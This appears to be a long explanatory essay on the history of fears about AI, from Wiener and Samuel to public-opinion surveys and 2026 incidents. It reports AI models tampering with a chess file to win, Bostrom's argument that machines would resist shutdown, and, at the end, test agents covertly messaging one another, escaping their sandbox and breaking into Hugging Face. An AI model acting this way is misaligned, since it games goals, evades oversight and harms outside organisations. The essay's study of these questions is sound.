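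The drone story began with Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force and spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

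The story spread around the world in early June, and some headlines left out the simulation, so a real person seemed to have died. The Air Force denied running any such test. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke", and that the scenario was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible. He may well be right, since a system that gains points by removing an obstacle has an incentive to remove it, even without resentment. But a thought experiment can only show that such a failure is conceivable, and the first reports seemed so important because they said it had been observed.

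### Can old false reports discredit a new one?

Most of these stories began with a real event or statement. May wrote threats into his robot's script, and Hamilton described a hypothetical as if it had happened. Other people then added motives or left out the detail that made the event ordinary. A few reports have no known event behind them. Snopes examined one by the UFO writer Linda Moulton Howe about robots that had killed scientists in Japan. Howe named no victims or factory, and claimed that the government had suppressed the news.

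A reader can check a new report by retelling it without verbs like "want" or "decide". Alpha's revolt then becomes a gun that went off while a man was loading it. Williams's death is just as serious when retold this way, because a heavy machine could still move while a man was in its path. For an AI agent that really does pursue a goal, the test would be too crude because it would leave out part of the explanation. In that case, the reader needs records of what the system did, preferably from someone with no reason to dramatise it.

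These cases are a reason to look for such records before believing a headline, but they don't show that the next report is likely to be false. A collection of false reports leaves out the true ones, so it can't show what share of all reports is false. AI agents did break into real organisations' computer systems in 2026, and a reader who dismissed every such headline because of Alpha would have been wrong about those break-ins.

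## What did scientists warn of before 2023, and how did their colleagues answer?

In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in the journal Science that machines able to learn might do great harm before anyone understood what they were doing. Four months later, Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation in the same journal. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that Samuel had written. Both agreed that the program could beat Samuel, but they disagreed about whether this was alarming. Most later arguments about AI, including those over Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings in 2014 and 2015, repeat parts of this exchange.

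### Turing and Asimov

The mathematician Alan Turing had raised the possibility nine years earlier. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 remark that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their power at critical times, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". That worry was more about pride than survival, but in another talk that year he said that intelligent machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing considered the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

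The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought the fear of robots irrational and called it the "Frankenstein complex". From 1939 he wrote stories to combat it, in which robots are humanity's servants and friends. Aberystwyth University quotes his argument that a robot is simply another artefact. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so engineers would build safety into robots too. In his fiction, robots are built to obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

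Asimov's comparison depends on engineers knowing how to specify the safety feature, which is easy for a banister and much harder for a rule like "do no harm". The science fiction writer Jack Williamson had already described this difficulty in *With Folded Hands* (1947). In Aberystwyth University's summary, his robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and they obey so literally that they will tranquillise or lobotomise people to keep them happy.

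### Wiener's argument

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he tried to warn readers of The New York Times that machines would do what people asked for, which might not be what they should have asked for. The editor rejected two drafts, according to Pessimists Archive. Wiener made the case at length in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December.

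He began by attacking a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People who believed this concluded that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and they dismissed Butler's predictions for that reason. Wiener used the checkers program as a counterexample. A simple program of this kind scores each possible move with a formula such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board)

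and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer chooses the factors and also the weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the program always plays in the same style. A learning program stops from time to time to look back over its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games best, and continues with those. The programmer still chooses the factors, but no longer the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of training the program could beat the person who had written it, with tactics that he had not foreseen.

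Wiener conceded that people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but he warned that they may understand it too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who falls over because his muscles, though sound, do not tell him what position he is in. An off switch does not help an operator who does not know when to use it. This is a good answer to Turing's suggestion about turning off the power, and to later writers who found the plug reassuring. *False Frankensteins*, for example, calls computers "our perfect slaves" and points out that people can unplug any of them.

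Finally, a machine pursues the goal it is given, which may differ from the goal its owner had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. No machine could learn to fight one from experience, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win under those rules while destroying the country. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make certain that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

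None of this requires a hostile machine. Wiener came closer to an uprising story when he compared machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This is the weakest part of the article because the slaves had interests of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Wiener did not explain why a machine would acquire any.

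### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in September that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by following the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

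Wiener had set out to refute this belief, which was common at the time. Good (1962) recalled hearing at computing conferences that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining the computers of the day. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky noted that people used to say much the same of the Devil, and he called the claim perfectly true in one sense and absolutely false in another.

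Samuel's reply also misses most of Wiener's argument. The genies in Wiener's article are dangerous because they do exactly what people tell them to. The machine in the bottle factory likewise has no will and carries out its instructions to the letter. The trouble could even arise from what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions", since making ever more bottles is one that follows from the owner's order. His reply works much better against the passage about slaves.

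Burck (1964) set out Samuel's position more fully in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine Fortune. Samuel argued that his program beat him only because it was fast and accurate and had a perfect memory, and that it used no technique people could not know. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he argued that people would first have to show them how, which would require understanding intelligence better than the machine did, so man "will necessarily be on top".

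He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. But by the article's own figures, ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred million times less.

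Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He also pointed out, fairly, that Wiener had underestimated computers in the early 1950s, when he denied that machines would soon transcribe speech or translate languages without human help.

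### Who was right?

Wiener's premise about unforeseen behaviour has held up best. The developers of a large AI model in 2026 choose its design, its training data and what the training rewards, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers, much as Samuel's program set its own weights. Developers often discover what a model can do, and what is wrong with it, only after training it.

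His premise about purposes has also held up, at least in small cases. In 2025 Palisade Research told several AI models to win against a powerful chess program, and some of them tampered with the file that recorded the pieces' positions, pursuing the goal as stated rather than the one their testers meant. But today's models are less like Wiener's genies than this suggests, because they usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. A model that cheats at chess may well be able to explain that its user wanted a fair game, so the difficulty now is less in getting models to understand a purpose than in getting them to pursue it.

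Wiener's premise about speed is still disputed. AI agents write and run programs faster than anyone can read them, and the agents that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 did things their developers had not intended. But other programs can monitor an agent at its own speed and cut off its access automatically, whereas Wiener was thinking of a human operator with a switch. Nobody yet knows whether automatic monitoring would work against a system much more capable than the monitor.

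Samuel was right that machines do not work by magic and that everything they do follows from their design, data and circumstances. But this gives people no control over a machine if they cannot predict what it will do. He was wrong that people must show a machine how to proceed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, without giving it worked solutions at that stage, and that the model began to recheck its own steps. Samuel was also wrong that people must understand intelligence better than their machines to build them, since researchers are still trying to find out how existing models work.

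Philosophers still disagree about whether such systems have a will, which matters a good deal for an uprising story but hardly at all for Wiener's warning. It is also unclear whether misaligned goals like those in the chess experiment could ever lead to a catastrophe, and neither man offered much argument either way.

### What the public heard

The exchange came when people were already anxious about automation. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Pessimists Archive. In 1961 Felicia Lamport published a comic poem in which scientists fear that misbehaving thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

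In February 1964, a few weeks before Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report published an interview with him titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?* The interviewer asked whether computers would get the upper hand over men, and whether talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction. Wiener replied that such talk was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He blamed laziness, cowardice and the worship of gadgets. If people made themselves less intelligent than their machines, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. He thought machines would certainly not learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

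Readers who knew Wiener only from this interview might have thought he was mainly a critic of human laziness, with a position close to Samuel's. He did give his technical argument in an answer about computers that could win a war "technically" and destroy everything, but the interviewer then asked how to program them. The magazine also quoted Robert Fano, who directed a large computer project at MIT. Fano compared trying to stop computer technology to trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and recommended dams to control the flow.

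Burck's feature for Fortune described three public fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would make people inferior, and that people would leave important decisions to them. Burck dismissed the first, but Wiener, in the preface to his last book, called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty that was no longer conjectural. On whether computers would make people inferior, Burck mostly agreed with Samuel but also quoted the optimists. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. The economist Herbert Simon stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

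The third fear was the closest to Wiener's. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Fortune's readers that he worried because machines did not think as men do and would handle only the situations that their programmers had anticipated. If they did think like men, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler added in Science that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide. Burck was probably right to complain that they were relying on supposition and assuming that people would take the worst possible course. He was probably also right to admit that "only fools will not be given pause" by what they said.

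### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion." Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

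The argument depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, never totaling more than 20. If each redesign instead adds one and a half times as much as the last, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, with no limit until something else runs out. Good's definition does not show which case is more realistic, and people who accept everything else he wrote still disagree about it.

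*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) was a hopeful paper, though Good is now often quoted as an early prophet of doom. It opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. The condition is strange because people would have to ask the machine how to control it, and could trust the answer only if they already had some control.

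In the paper, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to Superintelligence Record's *I. J. Good*, but nobody did. That does not refute his explosion argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed. In 1998, he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, though nobody read it out. In it, he suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

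### The second wave

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had extrapolated from the technology and ignored how society changes a technology as it spreads.

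The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more systematic case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. A clever enough machine might also behave well while it was weak. The paperclip example resembles Wiener's bottles, but Bostrom also explained why a machine without any human desires might resist its makers, which the comparison with slaves had not done. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* said he had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of existing ideas, and reported that supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides.

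In May 2014 Hawking and three colleagues wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December he told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Musk, the head of the car company Tesla, likened AI research to "summoning the demon" and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

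Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* replied scornfully in 2014. It claimed that Hawking had written about killer AI because of the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, and that science fiction "can trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves". It traced the idea back to *R.U.R.*, which it considered a play about class warfare that people had taken too literally.

Hawking and his colleagues mentioned the Johnny Depp film to warn readers against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. One of them, Stuart Russell, was a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley and did not need a film to draw his attention to the subject. Even if a film had prompted the article, that would not make its argument wrong. Popular Science had a better case against journalists who mentioned Skynet whenever they wrote about automation. Eden, on the other side of the debate, made the same complaint and also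 objected to the abuse of people who gave warnings. An American thinktank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

### Too far off, or impossible?

Many of the replies of 2014 and 2015 were about timing. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known one. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes his estimate that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", which he thought was too far away to work on productively. He repeated the Mars comparison for years, adding in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that we had not even landed on the planet yet. At a conference covered by Fortune (2016), he accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about,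 and did not mind others starting committees to study this as long as he did not have to join one. By 2017 he was also arguing that talk of evil AI distracted people from job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Ng's comparison is persuasive only if the problem can wait. If dangerous AI is fifty years away, researchers can take their time if making it safe takes ten years, but they should start at once if it takes fifty. Bostrom's supporters replied that safety might take decades, so the limitations of current AI did not show that safety work was premature. Later events count against Ng's claim that there was nothing useful to do, since within about ten years AI companies were employing researchers to look for misalignment in systems that the public was already using. The rest of his forecast has held so far, as no AI has turned evil in the sense he meant.

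Other critics seemed to reject the danger altogether, though their reasons often supported only the claim that it was not near. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) called machines that surpass and rule us science fiction because nobody had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent", but this showed only that no such system existed at the time. In Popular Science, the roboticist Daniel Wilson described a machine that could hold a conversation as "very fanciful" and more than any problem required. Within about a decade, hundreds of millions of people were using such machines.

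Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, collected the views of five sceptics, who were answering different questions. The economist David Autor wrote about jobs. The ethicist Deborah Johnson pointed out that people decide what to delegate to a machine, as Wiener had also said. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of a machine intelligence company, denied that there would be an intelligence explosion or any existential threat, but limited this claim to "the coming decades".

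The computer scientist Michael Littman called it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us. This is a good objection to an uprising story, but it does not answer Wiener's warning that machines could act faster than people can correct them. Littman himself worried about two examples of this, trading programs that could crash the economy and power grids that could overreact to fluctuations.

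Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research did not think people would lose control of AI, because they would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. His prediction can come true only if enough people take the warnings seriously.

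## Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

In 2014, Popular Science blamed a Johnny Depp film for Stephen Hawking's warning, drawing on a common belief that science fiction makes people afraid of AI. If this is true of the public, then stories about AI should be mostly alarming, people who know more of them should be more afraid, and the stories should cause the fear. Most news about AI is not alarming. There is little evidence on whether people who know the stories are more afraid, and even less on whether the stories cause the fear.

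### Is the news mostly alarming?

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) found that optimistic New York Times articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles from those years and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark any specific hopes or fears.

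Worry about losing control of AI still grew. As a share of AI articles, it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and the researchers found a similar rise in comments on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. But readers marked this worry only 231 times in thirty years, and one reader's vote was enough for a paragraph to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They also used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples to define loss of control, so their count mixes uprising stories with loss-of-control warnings like Norbert Wiener's.

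*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The share of AI articles with language of danger, such as words about risk, deception or crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In a sample of sentences with such language, AI was the source of the danger about a third of the time before the launch and about two-thirds of the time after it. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

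The number of articles changed far more than their content. The sites' average output rose from 132 articles a month to 842. On these figures, articles with danger language rose from about 50 a month to about 380, and would have reached nearly 320 even if their share had stayed the same. A daily news reader could have felt surrounded by warnings even though most articles contained none.

Studies of tone give a calmer picture. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, used software to classify 24,827 articles published up to November 2023. It rated 28% positive and 66% neutral, which leaves about 6% negative. These figures probably overstate how positive the coverage was, because about one article in eight came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute press releases. Later studies found a similar tone. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*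 covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), people coded 498 articles and rated 47% positive, although articles about companies may be friendlier than most.

The two kinds of study can both be right, because an article can describe a danger in a neutral tone, for example by calmly explaining how criminals clone voices. Tone and expectations about the future can also change in different directions. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, found that the tone of 14,752 American articles became slightly more negative over those years, while their language about the future became more positive.

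Some of the optimism about AI comes from people who develop or sell it. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT's release and found that the tone was generally cautious. The articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors.

Existential risk makes up a small part of news coverage of AI's harms and risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harm or risk from AI between 2022 and 2024. About 25% raised economic risks such as job losses, while 7.24% raised existential risks, which included loss of control and misalignment. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones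 (9.1% against 6.8%).

News about AI risks has become much more common. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) puts the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risks at 0.31% in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025. Leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil also commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change between 2020 and 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Readers may well remember such dramatic comparisons longer than articles about everyday uses of AI.

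Not all science fiction about robots is frightening, though it is hard to measure how much of it is. Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories to make people less afraid of them, and *Star Wars* has lovable robots.

### Are people who know the stories more afraid?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. For each one, they said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it likely.

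| Name of the idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
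| Alienation | Become better company than other people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The best-known fears are not consistently the ones that worry people most, though they should be if hearing an idea made people afraid of it. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence, though far fewer had heard of it. Familiarity is much more closely related to belief, since the four best-known ideas are also the four that the most people thought likely. Hearing an idea often may make it seem more plausible, as in an availability cascade, or people may talk more about ideas that are already plausible. The table compares ideas, not people, so it cannot show whether those who had heard of an uprising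 were more afraid of one than those who had not.

The word "uprising" is also misleading here. The researchers used it to name the idea, but respondents read only that AI might make computers "more powerful than us". Someone could worry about that without imagining a revolt, so the 45% doesn't measure how many people expect one.

Fiction may influence how people picture AI. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. One person answered "scary robots." But 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Films could still have influenced other answers, because people often forget where they got an image and the researchers didn't ask.

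It is also hard to find people who have not seen the films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19% had not seen any of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. That minority probably differs from everyone else in other ways too, such as age or interest in technology.

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), people in the United States, Canada and Australia mostly expressed worry and thought of AI as futuristic, while those in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. South Koreans stressed its usefulness. Hollywood's robot films have reached audiences in all these countries, so the films alone can hardly explain the differences. But the samples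 are not fully comparable. Kelley and colleagues recruited people online, which in poorer countries tends to over-represent city dwellers, and they warn that Indian panels are known for giving agreeable-sounding answers.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found a more direct link in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have made them afraid, or people who already distrusted such machines may have enjoyed these films more.

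### Do the stories cause the fear?

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign several hundred people to watch a film about a robot revolt, a film with a friendly robot or a film without robots, and ask them about AI immediately afterwards and again a month later. Random assignment should make the groups about equally afraid at the start. The second survey is needed because a film can leave people nervous for an evening without changing their beliefs.

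There is very little direct evidence on whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Martina Mara and Markus Appel, 2015) comes fairly close to providing some. It describes a field experiment in which about seventy people met a humanlike robot after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did. So fiction can make people more comfortable with a robot, at least for a short time. But the experiment was small, eeriness is not the same as fear of AI, and a film about murderous robots might have a different effect.

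Without better experiments, other explanations are at least as plausible. One is that some people worry more about AI in general. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, including job losses and plagiarism, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. Someone who worries about AI taking jobs is therefore likely to worry about other things it might do, whether or not they watch science fiction. Temperament may be part of the reason. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, in both China and Germany.

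Experts' warnings may also matter more than films. The same review cites Neri and Cozman, who argue that experts' public statements have made people more aware of existential risk. It also cites research in which better-educated people and those who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, which does not fit the idea that the public fears AI out of ignorance and because of films. But when Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. Knowing more about AI seems to have different effects on different people, though those who choose to work on it may have liked it from the start.

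People don't simply adopt the tone of the news, either. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes research by Carma, a media monitoring company. Carma rated 57% of 12,000 articles from 2025 as optimistic, but the 6,300 people it surveyed were less positive than the coverage in most of the countries it compared. Chief executives were the most visible and most positive commentators in the articles, and readers may have discounted what they said.

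Audiences have watched robots rebel since *R.U.R.* was staged in 1921, and *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Stories this old cannot by themselves explain why alarm spread in 2026. They might still help explain what people imagined when they heard that an AI agent had escaped from its sandbox, even if the news itself was what frightened them.

### Do Westerners fear robots more than Japanese people do?

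People often say that the West fears robots because of stories like *Frankenstein*, while Japan grew up with friendly robots like the comic-book hero Astro Boy. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people in Western cultures tended to see robots as harmful and as a challenge to what makes humans special, while people in Japan did not. It also cites a comparison in which people in Japan and South Korea were more willing than people in Spain to buy a robot tutor.

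In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype of a robot-loving Japan suggests. They gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative. About half the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the others from universities, so they did not represent their countries. Still, if the difference between Japan and the West were as large as people say, it should have appeared even in this sample.

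The stereotype fits attitudes to AI better than attitudes to robots. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, people in Japan were among the least likely to say that products using AI made them nervous, and people in English-speaking countries were among the most likely. Kelley and colleagues did not include Japan in their eight-country survey, and South Korea is a poor substitute for it.

Even where attitudes to AI differ between countries, Japanese stories may not be the reason. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Japanese stories such as *Astro Boy* are unlikely to explain the excitement in Latin America. A country's hopes for economic growth might explain more, though this is a guess. Brauner and colleagues also cite a large cross-cultural study from 2025 that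 found individual differences shaped views of AI more than culture did.

### What people thought in 2026

American opinion of AI is now clearly negative. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also reported a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

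These figures measure different things. A person might think AI is developing too fast because of schools or jobs and never think about extinction. Quinnipiac did ask about extinction, but only whether people are concerned that it could happen. A nurse who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% might reasonably say she is somewhat concerned, because 5% is a lot for such an outcome. She would say no if a pollster asked whether AI will destroy humanity, and she might mention her daughter's job prospects if asked what worries her most about AI. Newspapers could write three very different headlines from her answers, even though all three were honest.

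This makes it hard to compare polls over time. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that 36% of the British public believed the development of AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Quinnipiac's figure ten years later was 73%. Fear may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from these two polls, because one was British and the other American, and because it is easier to be somewhat concerned about a possible threat than to believe that there is one.

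The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research that treats AI as a single thing, since people may welcome one use of it and object to another. But when Kelley and colleagues tested their survey on 1,300 Americans, answers were similar whether or not the survey defined AI. The five surveys that Our World in Data compared also suggest that wording affects how large the negative majority is more than whether there is one.

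People have usually worried more about jobs than about extinction. In the British poll from 2016, 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, compared with the 36% who saw a threat to survival. In ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, Bobby Duffy of King's College London says a newer survey shows real concern about what AI will do to jobs, particularly entry-level ones. Brauner and colleagues likewise conclude from American research that most people worry more about concrete problems, such as losing work, than about extinction.

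Researchers found the same order when they tried to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. If so, a film about the end of humanity may be a poor way to make people worry about AI, even if it frightens them. But the study appeared in November 2025, before the alarm of September 2026, so the order may have changed.

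## Did the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 prove the warnings right?

Much of the alarm of 2026 goes back to a July test in which OpenAI was checking AI models for hacking ability. The models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some commentators said the people who had warned about AI were right. Others blamed careless engineering or suspected OpenAI of advertising. The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal by means their makers never intended, but much weaker evidence that people will permanently lose control of them. How much it should change someone's mind depends largely on whether they would have expected such an incident even if the warnings were wrong.

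### What happened at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a research model it never planned to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and used versions less likely to refuse. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the sandbox could reach only an internal store of software packages.

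Agents had been getting around such limits for two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces this to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in the package store and found a way through it to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet, and from 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

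Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when an alert pointed to odd activity on its own network. By then, agents had taken over a research cluster there. OpenAI linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

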